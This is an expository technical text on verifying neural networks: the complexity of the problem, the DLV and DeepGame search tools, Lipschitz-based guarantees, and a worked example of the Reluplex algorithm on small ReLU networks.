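If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can decide every verification problem for ReLU networks in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in December 2026, so NP-completeness is strong evidence, though not proof, that no fast general algorithm exists.

NP-completeness also describes only the worst case. For any method, some family of networks will make the running time grow very quickly, but this can't be used to predict whether a particular network with 300 ReLUs will take a minute or a century to check. SAT is also NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely handle large industrial formulas. Katz and colleagues expected the same of their own algorithm, which in practice avoids most of the case splits. The networks in the proof are built to encode logic problems. Trained networks are not, so they may well be easier to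 check, though only experiments can establish by how much.

The annual verification competition includes SAT ReLU, a benchmark of networks built from these same gadgets. It is useful for checking verifiers because anyone can give the original formula to a SAT solver and compare the answers.

A counterexample is a short certificate that a network violates its specification, but nobody knows a type of certificate that is short for every network that meets its specification. Because deciding whether a violation exists is NP-complete, such a type of certificate would imply that NP equals coNP, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short certificate. Most complexity theorists consider this unlikely. A complete, independently checkable proof that a network meets its specification may therefore have to be extremely long in some cases.

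### Approximate answers

Computing the exact distance $r_0$ from an input to its nearest adversarial example is hard, so an engineer might settle for an approximate answer. A fast program could certify that there are no adversarial examples within some smaller distance $r$, but this is only useful if $r$ isn't far below $r_0$.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) proves that even approximating the distance can be hard. Unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of $(1 - o(1)) \ln n$ of the true distance for every ReLU network with $n$ neurons, where $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows. The natural logarithm $\ln n$ is about 7 for a thousand neurons and 14 for a million, so the theorem does not rule out approximations that would still be somewhat useful. It also measures distance by the sum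 of the changes to all coordinates (the $\ell_1$ norm), while most robustness specifications use the largest single change. Still, the theorem means that a fast verifier's loose bounds are not always due to poor engineering.

The paper also gives a stronger result that depends on the exponential time hypothesis, the unproved assumption that, roughly, 3-SAT takes exponential time. If the hypothesis is true, then for some constant $c$ between 0 and 1, no algorithm with running time $2^{o(n^c)}$ can achieve the same factor.

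### Networks with rounded numbers

These results are about exact arithmetic, but devices often save time and memory by running quantised networks, whose numbers have only a few bits. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot Hardware 3.0, designed for 8-bit networks. Rounding can change whether a network meets a specification, so a proof about the exact network does not guarantee that the quantised one meets it. Rounding also replaces the sloping part of a ReLU with a staircase, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of bits. This makes methods that rely on each node having only a few straight pieces extremely inefficient.

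Henzinger and colleagues proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard when the specification is in bit-vector logic, a language that can refer to the individual bits of a number. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP, and most researchers believe that it includes much more. Henzinger and colleagues attributed the additional hardness to the quantised networks. Alsmann and colleagues disagree and attribute it to the specification language. They separate the cases as follows:

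| Network | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
|---|---|---|
| Already stored at a certain precision | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact, with the number of bits to round to given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

According to these results, neither explanation is quite enough alone, because the problems in the upper row stay in NP even with bit-vector specifications. Verification becomes PSPACE-hard only when the number of bits is also a separate part of the input. A short entry such as "1,000,000" then means that the network's inputs are a million bits long, so a counterexample can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. A finished 8-bit network belongs in the upper row, where the certificate that Katz and colleagues originally proposed works unchanged because every number in a counterexample has a fixed length.

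### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. Two common ones are the sigmoid, $\sigma(x) = e^x/(e^x + 1)$, which rises from 0 to 1, and the hyperbolic tangent, which has a similar shape but rises from −1 to 1. These functions have no straight pieces, so there are no activation patterns to list, and it is not clear that a sound and complete verifier can exist.

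Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, connected neural network verification to a question that the logician Alfred Tarski raised in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides whether any statement about real numbers that uses only addition, multiplication and comparison is true. He asked whether such an algorithm still exists if the statements may also use the exponential function. Isac and colleagues proved that this question is equivalent to whether verification is decidable for networks that may combine ReLUs, sigmoids, hyperbolic tangents and a logarithmic variant of the ReLU. Tarski's question was still open when they wrote, and they knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer on smooth networks.

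Some restricted versions of the problem are decidable. *Verisig* (2018), a paper on networks that control physical systems, proves this for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about the weights. The problem also becomes easier if the verifier is allowed a small error, so that when asked whether an output can reach 0, it may answer "yes" if the output can reach only $-\varepsilon$. Isac and colleagues point out that the problem is then NP-complete, as it is for ReLU networks, and show how to express any specification built from linear inequalities in this form. Engineers lose little in practice, since a requirement that fails when the output moves by a billionth was probably too tight.

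### The first attempts

The earliest work on verifying neural networks studied networks with sigmoids, which it approximated. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*, studied a network that used three hidden neurons to predict one coordinate of the tip of an industrial robot arm from the arm's six joint angles. The specification required the prediction to stay within a certain range for all allowed joint angles.

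Pulina and Tacchella covered the sigmoid curve with boxes of width $p$. The slope of the sigmoid is never more than 1/4, so the curve rises by at most $p/4$ across each box, and a box of that height can contain it. A solver then searched the boxes for a violation. When it found one, the program ran the real network on the same input. If the real network showed no violation, the program made the boxes narrower and tried again.

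All the training examples had positions within 0.35 metres of the centre, but the program could guarantee only that predictions stayed within 0.575 metres. When it tested a limit of 0.55 metres, it found a real counterexample. Retraining the network on the false alarms as well reduced the guaranteed limit to 0.45 metres.

Solving time rose steeply with precision, even for a network with only three hidden neurons. To check a range of 0.65 metres, the solver needed 0.13 seconds with $p = 0.5$, about 30 seconds with $p = 0.05$, and about 27 hours with $p = 0.005$, and it gave the same answer each time.

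Pulina and Tacchella compared the leading SMT solvers on problems of this kind to see whether better solvers might help. Tacchella (2011), in *Checking Safety of Neural Networks with SMT Solvers*, reports that the encodings were hard enough for all of them to limit verification in practice. Pulina and Tacchella (2012) followed with a more extensive evaluation. According to Katz and colleagues, the networks in this line of work had at most 20 hidden nodes, compared with 300 in a single ACAS Xu network.

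## Huang et al.: searching a region layer by layer

Pulina and Tacchella gave their solver the whole network as one set of constraints, which was practical only for very small networks. In 2016, Huang and colleagues at the University of Oxford presented DLV (Deep Learning Verification), a tool that instead picks a finite number of points near the original image and runs the network on them. Running even a large network takes little computation, so DLV could work on image classifiers with millions of parameters. But these runs only test the chosen points unless a further argument extends the results to the rest of the region.

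### Regions, manipulations and ladders

The user chooses an image and a region around it, on the usual assumption that a person would give the whole region one label. Huang and colleagues call the network safe if it also gives the whole region one label. When the region is a box of pixel values, this property is local robustness. They also allow the region to be a box of activations, the values that the nodes of a hidden layer compute.

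Within the region, only some dimensions may change, and only in steps of a fixed size. A manipulation moves one or more of these dimensions by one step, up or down. Two dimensions allow eight manipulations, four that change one coordinate and four that change both. In general, $d$ dimensions allow $3^d - 1$ manipulations, because each dimension can go up, go down or stay, and the case where they all stay doesn't count.

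A ladder is a chain of manipulations that starts at the original point and continues until the next step would leave the region. The ladders form a tree that branches into every possible manipulation at every point. The boxes spanned by the steps must cover the whole region. The network is "safe with respect to the manipulations" if the label stays the same along every ladder.

### What the theorems guarantee

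If every point in the region has the same label, then no ladder contains a label change, because ladders consist of points in the region (Theorem 1). Verification needs the converse, which holds if the manipulations are minimal (Theorem 2). In that case, if no ladder contains a label change, the whole region has one label. A manipulation is minimal if it doesn't jump over any point whose label differs from the labels at both ends of the step.

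The small network that computes $|x|$ shows why the condition matters. Suppose again that it labels an input "far" when the output is at least 0.5 and "near" otherwise. Take the input 0.6, a region from −0.6 to 1.8, and a step of 1.2. The ladders visit only −0.6, 0.6 and 1.8, which the network labels "far". The step from 0.6 to −0.6 skips every input between −0.5 and 0.5, all of which are "near". Any step shorter than 1 would have landed on one of them. But knowing that a step is short enough requires knowing how wide the "near" interval is, and a verifier is supposed to find out whether such an interval exists.

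So the assumption of minimality already contains much of the conclusion. Huang and colleagues accept that computing minimal manipulations is impractical, but point out that digital images are discrete. A pixel usually has 256 brightness levels, so a search in steps of one level would cover every image in the region that a file could store, and would be a proof. They call this search exhaustive but impractical. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels and a permitted change of 0.1, each pixel can move by up to 25 levels in either direction, which allows up to $51^{784}$ images, a number with 1,339 digits.

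### Moving into the hidden layers

Since DLV has to use larger steps, it may miss a label change in the input layer. It then repeats the search in the next layer with finer steps. Huang and colleagues justify this with the common view that a deep network gradually transforms images so that the classes are easier to separate.

When DLV moves to a new layer, the region there, traced back to the previous layer, must cover the previous region. Each manipulation in the previous layer must also have the same effect as some chain of manipulations in the new layer. By Theorem 3, if the manipulations match in this way, safety with respect to those in the deeper layer implies safety with respect to those in the earlier layer. DLV continues through the layers until it finds a label change or reaches the output. The manipulations become finer along the way, but nothing shows that they ever become minimal.

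DLV uses Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver, to connect the layers. One query checks whether every point of the earlier region has a counterpart in the new region, and DLV enlarges the new region until this holds. Another checks whether, for every point and every manipulation in the earlier layer, a chain of at most $h$ steps in the new layer reaches the corresponding point. When Huang and colleagues required an exact match, the steps often became so small that the search took too long, so they accept a chain that passes within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the target. In their image experiments the tolerance was 1.0, the same as the step size.

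Z3 also has to turn hidden activations back into images. It works backwards one layer at a time, looking for values in the previous layer that would produce the given ones, but often none exist. The first hidden layer of the digit network has 21,632 activations computed from 784 pixels, so most combinations of activations don't correspond to any image. DLV discards a point when Z3 finds no image for it. If several images lead to the same activations, they also have the same label, so DLV can use any of them.

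Working in hidden layers makes the specification harder to interpret. A person can't tell from a list of activations whether the picture still shows a 7. When DLV changes an activation by 1, the picture may change invisibly or substantially, depending on the weights. So until Z3 has produced an image, it is hard to check the starting assumption that a person would give everything in a hidden-layer region the same label.

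### An example in two dimensions

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the method on a network that classifies points in the plane as above or below a curve. The network has three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each and is more than 99% accurate after training on 5,000 points.

The input is $x = (3.59, 1.11)$. The region extends 1.0 in each direction, so it is the square

$$[2.59,\ 4.59] \times [0.11,\ 2.11],$$

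and the step size is also 1.0. The eight manipulations lead to the four corners of the square and the midpoints of its four sides. The network gives all eight the same label as $x$. The curve does pass through the square, however, and the region contains points with the other label. The network is safe with respect to these manipulations and unsafe in the ordinary sense.

DLV then moves to the first hidden layer and selects two of its 20 nodes, 17 and 19. It lets node 17 vary by 3.6 in each direction and node 19 by 3.52. When DLV traces the new steps back to the plane, they reach different points from before, and one of these points is a counterexample because it has the other label.

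The refinement succeeds here, but the example also shows that a "safe" result from a single layer can be wrong. DLV would have called this region safe if it had stopped after the input layer. Here we can check the answer against a picture of the plane. There is no such picture for an image with hundreds of dimensions, and the steps in every layer could miss a label change.

### Treating features as independent

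In two dimensions, DLV can try every manipulation. For the digit network, Huang and colleagues let it change 150 activations, which gives $3^{150} - 1$ possible manipulations, a 72-digit number and far too many for any computer to try.

Huang et al. make the search feasible by dividing the selected dimensions into features, small groups that they assume are independent of each other. In the image experiments each feature has five dimensions and so allows $3^5 - 1 = 242$ manipulations. With 150 dimensions there are 30 features, and searching them one after another takes 7,260 manipulations. DLV can search the features in a fixed order, which they call single-path search. In multi-path search it explores many orders using Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible sequences at random and spends more time on the promising ones.

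The drawback is that DLV no longer tries every combination. Suppose the label changes only when an activation $u$ in one feature and an activation $v$ in another both go up. If the search leaves the first feature with $u$ lowered and then moves on to the second, it never tries raising both. The assumption of independence rules such cases out, but the method doesn't check it. There is no particular reason to expect a trained network to satisfy it, since every node in a fully connected layer adds up contributions from all the nodes in the previous layer.

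DLV also leaves most of a layer's dimensions unchanged. It changes only those whose activations are furthest from the layer's average, on the theory that these carry the most explicit information. For the digit network, it selects 150 dimensions, about 0.7% of the layer. Huang and colleagues also tried choosing dimensions by their derivatives, but this worked less well in their experiments.

### Experiments on image classifiers

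Huang et al. ran their experiments on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Their network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 600,810 parameters and an accuracy above 99%. For most of the digits they tried, DLV found a change of label after altering at most 100 activations in the first hidden layer, and sometimes at most 30. This took up to several minutes per image. When they limited the search to 40 activations, DLV searched all the layers for some images without finding an error and reported those images as safe.

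The network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 1,250,858 parameters. Here DLV could change 500 activations, and finding an error took between a few seconds and 20 minutes. The altered photographs are visibly different from the originals, but a person can still recognize what they show.

On German traffic signs, with up to 1,000 activations, DLV took about 20 minutes to alter an image of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit of 30, with a confidence of 0.79. It took only seconds to make the network classify a speed limit of 80 as one of 30, with a confidence of 0.99.

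The largest network was VGG16, which has 138 million parameters and sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. DLV started in the second layer, which has more than 3.2 million dimensions, and could change up to 20,000 of them. It found an error for one street sign after 6,346 changes, when the network labelled the sign a bird house. For another it found none, and Huang and colleagues report that image as safe for 20,000 dimensional changes. If they mean this as a proof, the claim is much too strong, because the number of manipulations in 20,000 dimensions has 9,543 digits and DLV tried only a tiny fraction of them. In a caption in the same paper, they write more accurately that they could not find an adversarial example.

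They also compared DLV with two methods that only look for adversarial examples and make no claim to prove anything. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) calculates for each pixel whether making it lighter or darker would increase the network's error, then moves all the pixels by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction. The Jacobian saliency map algorithm (JSMA) estimates which pixels have the most influence on the output and changes a few of those strongly. The test used 500 random MNIST images, with DLV in single-path mode:

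| Method and setting | Images with an error found | Average Euclidean distance | Average Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | 17.5% | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 70.9% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| FGSM, $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | 97.2% | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| DLV, 75 dimensions | 52.3% | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| DLV, 150 dimensions | 79% | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| DLV, 450 dimensions | 98% | 0.27 | 0.09 |
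| JSMA, $\theta = 0.1$ | 92% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| JSMA, $\theta = 0.4$ | 99% | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The distances appear to be scaled by the size of the image, so they are useful only for comparing the rows. At the highest success rates, JSMA needed the smallest changes and FGSM the largest, with DLV in between. But on one image of a 7, DLV with multi-path search found a picture that the network classified as a 3 and that was slightly closer to the original than JSMA's.

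With 75 dimensions, DLV found no errors for almost half of the images, while JSMA found errors for 99% of the same images, with smaller changes on average. DLV may still have been right about the regions it searched, because JSMA's pictures may lie outside them. But a person who took "no error found" to mean that the network was reliable on that image would usually have been mistaken.

### What DLV proves

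The errors that DLV found are certain, and the three theorems are proved. However, the theorems do not guarantee the "safe" results, because they require minimal manipulations and a complete tree of ladders, and the image experiments had neither. The experiments did succeed in finding errors, in much larger networks than any verifier could handle at the time. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that verification takes time exponential in the number of features and is prohibitive for larger images.

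Outside reviewers reached similar conclusions. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) warns that a search over discrete points can miss violations unless the points are dense enough, which makes soundness difficult to guarantee. According to *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), DLV always reaches an answer, but is sound only if its search tree is minimal. Huang and colleagues think of DLV as a search for errors, so they call the property that depends on minimality "completeness" instead, meaning that DLV finds an error whenever there is one.

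The 2019 survey also includes a simplified version of DLV that avoids the problem. It bases a "holds" result only on a region that contains every possible output, as other sound but incomplete verifiers do. It uses the search through the layers only to find counterexamples.

### Lipschitz bounds in place of minimal steps

DLV had no way to tell how far the result at one point extends to its surroundings. Members of the same group later filled this gap with a Lipschitz constant, a number $K$ such that the output never changes by more than $K$ times the change in the input:

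$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|.$$

For the network that computes $|x|$, $K = 1$. At $x = 0.8$ the output is 0.8, which is 0.3 above the threshold for "far", so any input within 0.3 of $x$ must also be "far". One run of the network is therefore enough to prove local robustness at 0.8 for $\delta = 0.2$.

Fully connected layers, ReLUs, sigmoids and most other common layers have Lipschitz constants, and multiplying these gives a Lipschitz constant for the whole network. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) extends the argument to recurrent networks, which process sequences. But the product can be far larger than the smallest valid constant, in which case each run covers only a tiny neighbourhood.

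Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, used this idea to replace minimality. They describe the search as a game in which one player picks a visual feature of the image and the other picks pixels within it, and they explore the game with Monte Carlo tree search. If the points on a grid with spacing $\tau$ include no adversarial example, they conclude that there is none between the points either, provided that

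$$\tau \le \frac{2\ell}{K}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the smallest change in the network's confidence that accompanies a change of label, anywhere in the input space. Huang et al. suggest estimating it from the training and test images. But over all real-valued inputs, $\ell$ is zero for any network that uses more than one label, because the confidences just on either side of a border between labels are almost equal, which is also a problem for global robustness. So no grid is fine enough to meet the condition as they state it.

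Even with a usable condition, the search would be too large to finish. Wicker and colleagues estimate the number of game states at roughly $1000^{20}$ for small images and $50000^{100}$ for those in the ImageNet competition. But the method found errors very quickly. They tested it on the winning network from a public competition to recognize traffic lights in dashboard-camera images. Changing about five of an image's 37,632 input values was enough on average to change the label, and finding those changes took 0.3 seconds per image. In one case, changing a single pixel made the network classify a red light as green with 90% confidence.

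A year later, *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) replaced the single gap $\ell$ with the margin at each grid point, which is the winning label's lead over the runner-up. The calculation is the same as in the $|x|$ example. If the margin at a grid point is large enough relative to the Lipschitz constants, every input in the surrounding cell has the same label. If this is true of every cell, the region is safe, without any assumption about minimal steps.

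Their tool, DeepGame, computes upper and lower bounds on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Any adversarial example gives an upper bound, and a systematic search outwards from the original image gives a lower bound. For one MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound was 2.84 in Euclidean distance and the lower bound was 0.012. The lower bound is a guarantee if the Lipschitz constant is valid, but it is so small that making one pixel lighter by about three of its 255 levels reaches it. Each round of the search for upper bounds took minutes, while the rounds for lower bounds grew from minutes to hours. When Wu and colleagues let more pixels vary within the same time limit, the bounds moved further apart.

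They also compared DeepGame with older tools, including DLV, at finding adversarial examples that change as few pixels as possible. On MNIST, DLV changed 13 pixels on average and took three minutes per image, while DeepGame changed six and took four seconds.

Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, dropped the fixed grid and used earlier results to choose where to run the network next. Suppose their tool, DeepGO, has to find the minimum of $|x|$ between −1 and 1, given only that $K = 2$ is a valid constant. It first runs the network at both ends and gets 1 each time. From either end, the output can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance, so it could be as low as −1 in the middle, at $x = 0$. DeepGO therefore runs the network at 0 next and gets 0. The minimum is now at most 0, and the same reasoning on each half shows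 that it is at least −0.5. Two more runs, at −0.25 and 0.25, raise the lower limit to −0.125. DeepGO continues until the two limits are as close as the user wants.

The guarantee depends on $K$. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues also propose estimating $K$ as the steepest slope between the points tried so far, multiplied by a safety factor. They argue that the method still converges with this estimate. But the search stops after finitely many runs, and the measured slopes don't reflect a narrow dip between two of those points. The estimate can then be too low and the lower limit wrong, much as DLV's steps can skip over a label change.

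The method works for any kind of layer that has a valid constant. The number of runs depends heavily on how many inputs may vary, but not directly on the size of the network, because DeepGO treats several dimensions as nested one-dimensional problems. If each dimension takes ten runs, five inputs take 100,000 runs, and all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit would take $10^{784}$.

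## Katz et al.: the Reluplex algorithm

DLV and its successors test a region by running the network at selected points. In 2017, Katz and colleagues at Stanford University returned to the approach that Pulina and Tacchella had used on very small networks, describing the whole network as a set of constraints. An UNSAT result then applies to the whole region, including the points between those on a grid.

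The main obstacle to this approach is the number of activation patterns. Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex") extends the simplex method to postpone the choice between active and inactive for each ReLU, and for many ReLUs the choice is never needed.

### How simplex searches for a solution

Simplex turns a list of linear inequalities into equations and bounds. Albarghouthi uses this example:

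$$x + y \ge 0, \qquad -2x + y \ge 2, \qquad -10x + y \ge -5.$$

Each left-hand side gets a variable of its own:

$$s_1 = x + y, \qquad s_2 = -2x + y, \qquad s_3 = -10x + y,$$

with the bounds $s_1 \ge 0$, $s_2 \ge 2$ and $s_3 \ge -5$. The list of equations is the tableau. The variables on the left of the equations are basic, and those on the right are non-basic. Simplex can change a non-basic variable directly, which is an update, and then recalculates the basic variables from the equations. The equations therefore hold at every moment, and only the bounds can be violated.

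All variables start at 0. This violates the bound on $s_2$, which should be at least 2. Lowering $x$ to −1 raises $s_2$ to exactly 2. Simplex now swaps the roles of $s_2$ and $x$, so that it can hold $s_2$ at 2 while it deals with the other bounds. This swap is a pivot. It solves the equation for $s_2$ for $x$ instead, and puts the result into the other equations:

$$x = 0.5y - 0.5s_2, \qquad s_1 = 1.5y - 0.5s_2, \qquad s_3 = -4y + 5s_2.$$

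The change to $x$ lowered $s_1$ to −1, below its bound of 0. Raising $y$ to 2/3 brings $s_1$ back to 0, and the equations then give $x = -2/3$ and $s_3 = 22/3$. (Albarghouthi prints 7/3 for $s_3$, but this error doesn't affect the outcome.) All the bounds hold, so the answer is SAT. Katz and colleagues pivot first and update afterwards, which has the same effect.

Suppose a basic variable is too small. A non-basic variable in its equation has slack if it can move in the direction that raises the basic variable without violating its own bounds. If its coefficient is positive, it must be below its upper bound; if its coefficient is negative, it must be above its lower bound. When no variable in the equation has slack, the basic variable can't be repaired, and simplex returns UNSAT. Another of Albarghouthi's examples ends this way:

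$$x + y \ge 0, \qquad -x - 2y \ge 2, \qquad -x + y \ge 1.$$

After two pivots, the third equation is $s_3 = -3s_1 - 2s_2$. To raise $s_3$, simplex would have to lower $s_1$ or $s_2$, but they can't go below 0 and 2, respectively. So $s_3$ is at most −4, which contradicts its lower bound of 1. This is easy to check by hand, since adding three times the first inequality, twice the second, and the third gives $0 \ge 5$.

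Simplex can loop forever if it makes unlucky choices of variables. Bland's rule prevents this by putting the variables in a fixed order and always choosing the first one that qualifies, so the search never returns to an earlier set of basic variables. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that simplex is complete only with suitable selection rules of this kind.

### Two variables for each ReLU

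A ReLU isn't linear and so doesn't fit into the tableau, so Katz and colleagues represent it by two variables. The backward-facing variable $b$ is the weighted sum from the previous layer, and the forward-facing variable $f$ is the value passed to the next layer. All the connections between layers are then linear equations. Reluplex keeps the remaining requirement, $f = \max(0, b)$, in a separate list of $(b, f)$ pairs.

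Simplex works on the equations and bounds and ignores this list, so it may arrive at values such as $b = 0$ and $f = 0.5$, which no real run of the network could produce. Reluplex leaves such a pair broken at first and repairs it later. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) describes this as a lazy treatment of ReLUs, in the hope that many will turn out to be irrelevant to the property.

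An ordinary SMT solver uses its SAT engine to decide whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Reluplex handles ReLUs in the theory solver instead, so the SAT engine manages only the case splits that the theory solver triggers.

Reluplex keeps simplex's rules for updates, pivots and failure. It adds four rules and replaces the old success rule with a stricter one:

| Rule | When it applies | Effect |
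|---|---|---|
| Update $b$ | The pair is broken, $b$ is non-basic and $f \ge 0$ | Sets $b$ to $f$ |
| Update $f$ | The pair is broken and $f$ is non-basic | Sets $f$ to $\max(0, b)$ |
| Pivot for ReLU | $b$ or $f$ is basic | Makes it non-basic, so that an update is possible |
| Split | The bounds on $b$ allow both signs | Creates two problems, one with $b \ge 0$ and one with $b \le 0$ |
| Success | All bounds and all pairs hold | Returns SAT |

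The rules can be applied in many orders. Katz and colleagues first repair all the violated bounds, then one broken pair, then any bounds that this repair has violated, and so on. Albarghouthi adds a precaution that they don't state, which is to make both variables in a pair non-basic before repairing it. Otherwise one of them may depend on the other, and an update that moves both can leave the pair broken.

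### A complete run on the absolute-value network

Katz and colleagues demonstrate the rules on the small network that computes $|x|$. The question is whether some input between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Let $b_1$ and $f_1$ be the two variables of the first ReLU, $b_2$ and $f_2$ those of the second, and $y$ the output. The network requires $b_1 = x$, $b_2 = -x$ and $y = f_1 + f_2$. In the tableau, these become

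$$a_1 = -x + b_1, \qquad a_2 = x + b_2, \qquad a_3 = -f_1 - f_2 + y,$$

where $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are extra variables whose lower and upper bounds are both 0. The other bounds are $0 \le x \le 1$, $0.5 \le y \le 1$, $f_1 \ge 0$ and $f_2 \ge 0$. There are no bounds on $b_1$ and $b_2$. At the start $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are basic, and every variable is 0.

**Step 1.** The output $y$ is below 0.5. It is non-basic, so an update can set it to 0.5. This raises $a_3$ to 0.5, which violates its bound.

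**Step 2.** To lower $a_3$, either $f_1$ or $f_2$ has to rise. ($y$ can't fall, because it is already at its lower bound.) Reluplex pivots $a_3$ with $f_1$, which gives

$$f_1 = -f_2 + y - a_3,$$

and sets $a_3$ back to 0. Now $f_1$ is 0.5 and all the bounds hold. An ordinary linear program would be finished at this point. But the first ReLU pair is broken, since $b_1 = 0$ and $f_1 = 0.5$.

**Step 3.** $b_1$ is non-basic, so Reluplex can set it to 0.5 to match $f_1$. Both ReLU constraints now hold, but $a_1$ has risen to 0.5.

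**Step 4.** Reluplex pivots $a_1$ with $x$. The tableau becomes

$$x = b_1 - a_1, \qquad a_2 = b_1 + b_2 - a_1, \qquad f_1 = -f_2 + y - a_3.$$

Setting $a_1$ back to 0 raises $x$ to 0.5. It also raises $a_2$ to 0.5, because $a_2$ now depends on $a_1$.

**Step 5.** Reluplex pivots $a_2$ with $b_2$, which gives $b_2 = -b_1 + a_1 + a_2$, and sets $a_2$ back to 0. This lowers $b_2$ to −0.5. The second pair holds as well, because $\max(0, -0.5) = 0$.

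| After step | $x$ | $b_1$ | $f_1$ | $b_2$ | $f_2$ | $y$ | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

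Every bound and both pairs now hold, so Reluplex returns SAT with the input $x = 0.5$. Running the network on 0.5 confirms the output of 0.5. Reluplex never had to assume that a ReLU was active or inactive.

The run was also somewhat lucky, because the rules would equally have allowed a pivot of $a_2$ with $b_1$ in step 5. Setting $a_2$ back to 0 would then have lowered $b_1$ and $x$ to 0 and returned all nine variables to their values after step 2. The search could repeat this loop indefinitely. Bland's rule doesn't prevent this, because it only guarantees that each round of simplex ends, and this loop also includes a ReLU repair.

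### When repairs fail

If the constraints have no solution at all, then no choice of pivots will make the repairs succeed. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives the first steps of a run on such a problem. The network has two inputs between −2 and 2, and its output is

$$y = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - x_2).$$

Reluplex has to determine from the constraints whether $y$ can be −5 or less. The answer is no, since $y = -|x_1 + x_2|$ is never below −4.

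Simplex first reaches $y = -5$ by setting $f_1 = 1$ and $f_2 = 4$. The second pair is broken, so Reluplex raises $b_2$ to 4. The equations then require $x_1 = x_2 = -2$, which makes $b_1 = -4$. Now the first pair is broken, because $f_1$ is 1 and should be 0. Lowering $f_1$ to 0 would raise $y$ to −4, which is above the limit again. Simplex could compensate by raising $f_2$ to 5, but then $b_2$ would also have to be 5, and the inputs limit it to 4.

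A case split on the first ReLU settles the matter:

- If it is active, then $b_1 \ge 0$ and $f_1 = b_1$. Since $b_2 = -b_1$, the second ReLU must be inactive, so $y = -b_1$, which is at least −4.
- If it is inactive, then $b_1 \le 0$ and $f_1 = 0$. The second ReLU must be active, so $y = -b_2$, which is again at least −4.

Both cases contradict $y \le -5$, so the answer is UNSAT.

Each case split can double the remaining work. Katz and colleagues therefore have Reluplex count how often it has repaired each pair or pivoted one of its variables for a repair, and split a ReLU only when its count reaches five, a threshold they chose by experiment. A low threshold would split ReLUs that a few more repairs might have settled, while a high one would waste time on repairs that can't succeed. The rule also concentrates splits on the ReLUs that need repeated repair, and it never splits a ReLU whose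 pair stays intact throughout the search.

### Settling ReLUs through tighter bounds

In the last example, the split on one ReLU also determined the state of the other. Reluplex finds such consequences by deriving new bounds from the tableau. Suppose a row of the tableau is $x_i = \sum_j c_j x_j$, and each $x_j$ lies between $l_j$ and $u_j$. The smallest value that the right-hand side can take gives a lower bound for $x_i$:

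$$l_i = \sum_{c_j > 0} c_j\, l_j + \sum_{c_j < 0} c_j\, u_j.$$

Exchanging $l$ and $u$ on the right-hand side gives an upper bound. Reluplex adopts a derived bound when it is tighter than the existing one. These bounds don't depend on the current values of the variables, so they remain valid as the search continues. Each new bound can also help tighten others.

Once the bounds on $b$ rule out one sign, Reluplex can replace the ReLU with a linear equation without splitting. A bound of 0 is enough, because both formulas for the ReLU give 0 there. In the run on the $|x|$ network, this would have made the repairs unnecessary. The input lies between 0 and 1, so $b_1 = x$ is never negative and $b_2 = -x$ is never positive. The first ReLU is therefore active and the second inactive, so only a linear program remains.

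Limits on the input have the same effect before the search begins, but Reluplex can use it again after every split. Assuming that $b \ge 0$ gives $b$ a new lower bound. This may tighten the bounds on other variables and determine the states of further ReLUs, whose equations in turn provide more bounds. In experiments on the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds determined the states of all the others. For a network with 300 ReLUs, this means about 30 splits, which give at most about a billion combinations of cases to check. They don't report how often so few splits were enough, and the algorithm doesn't guarantee it.

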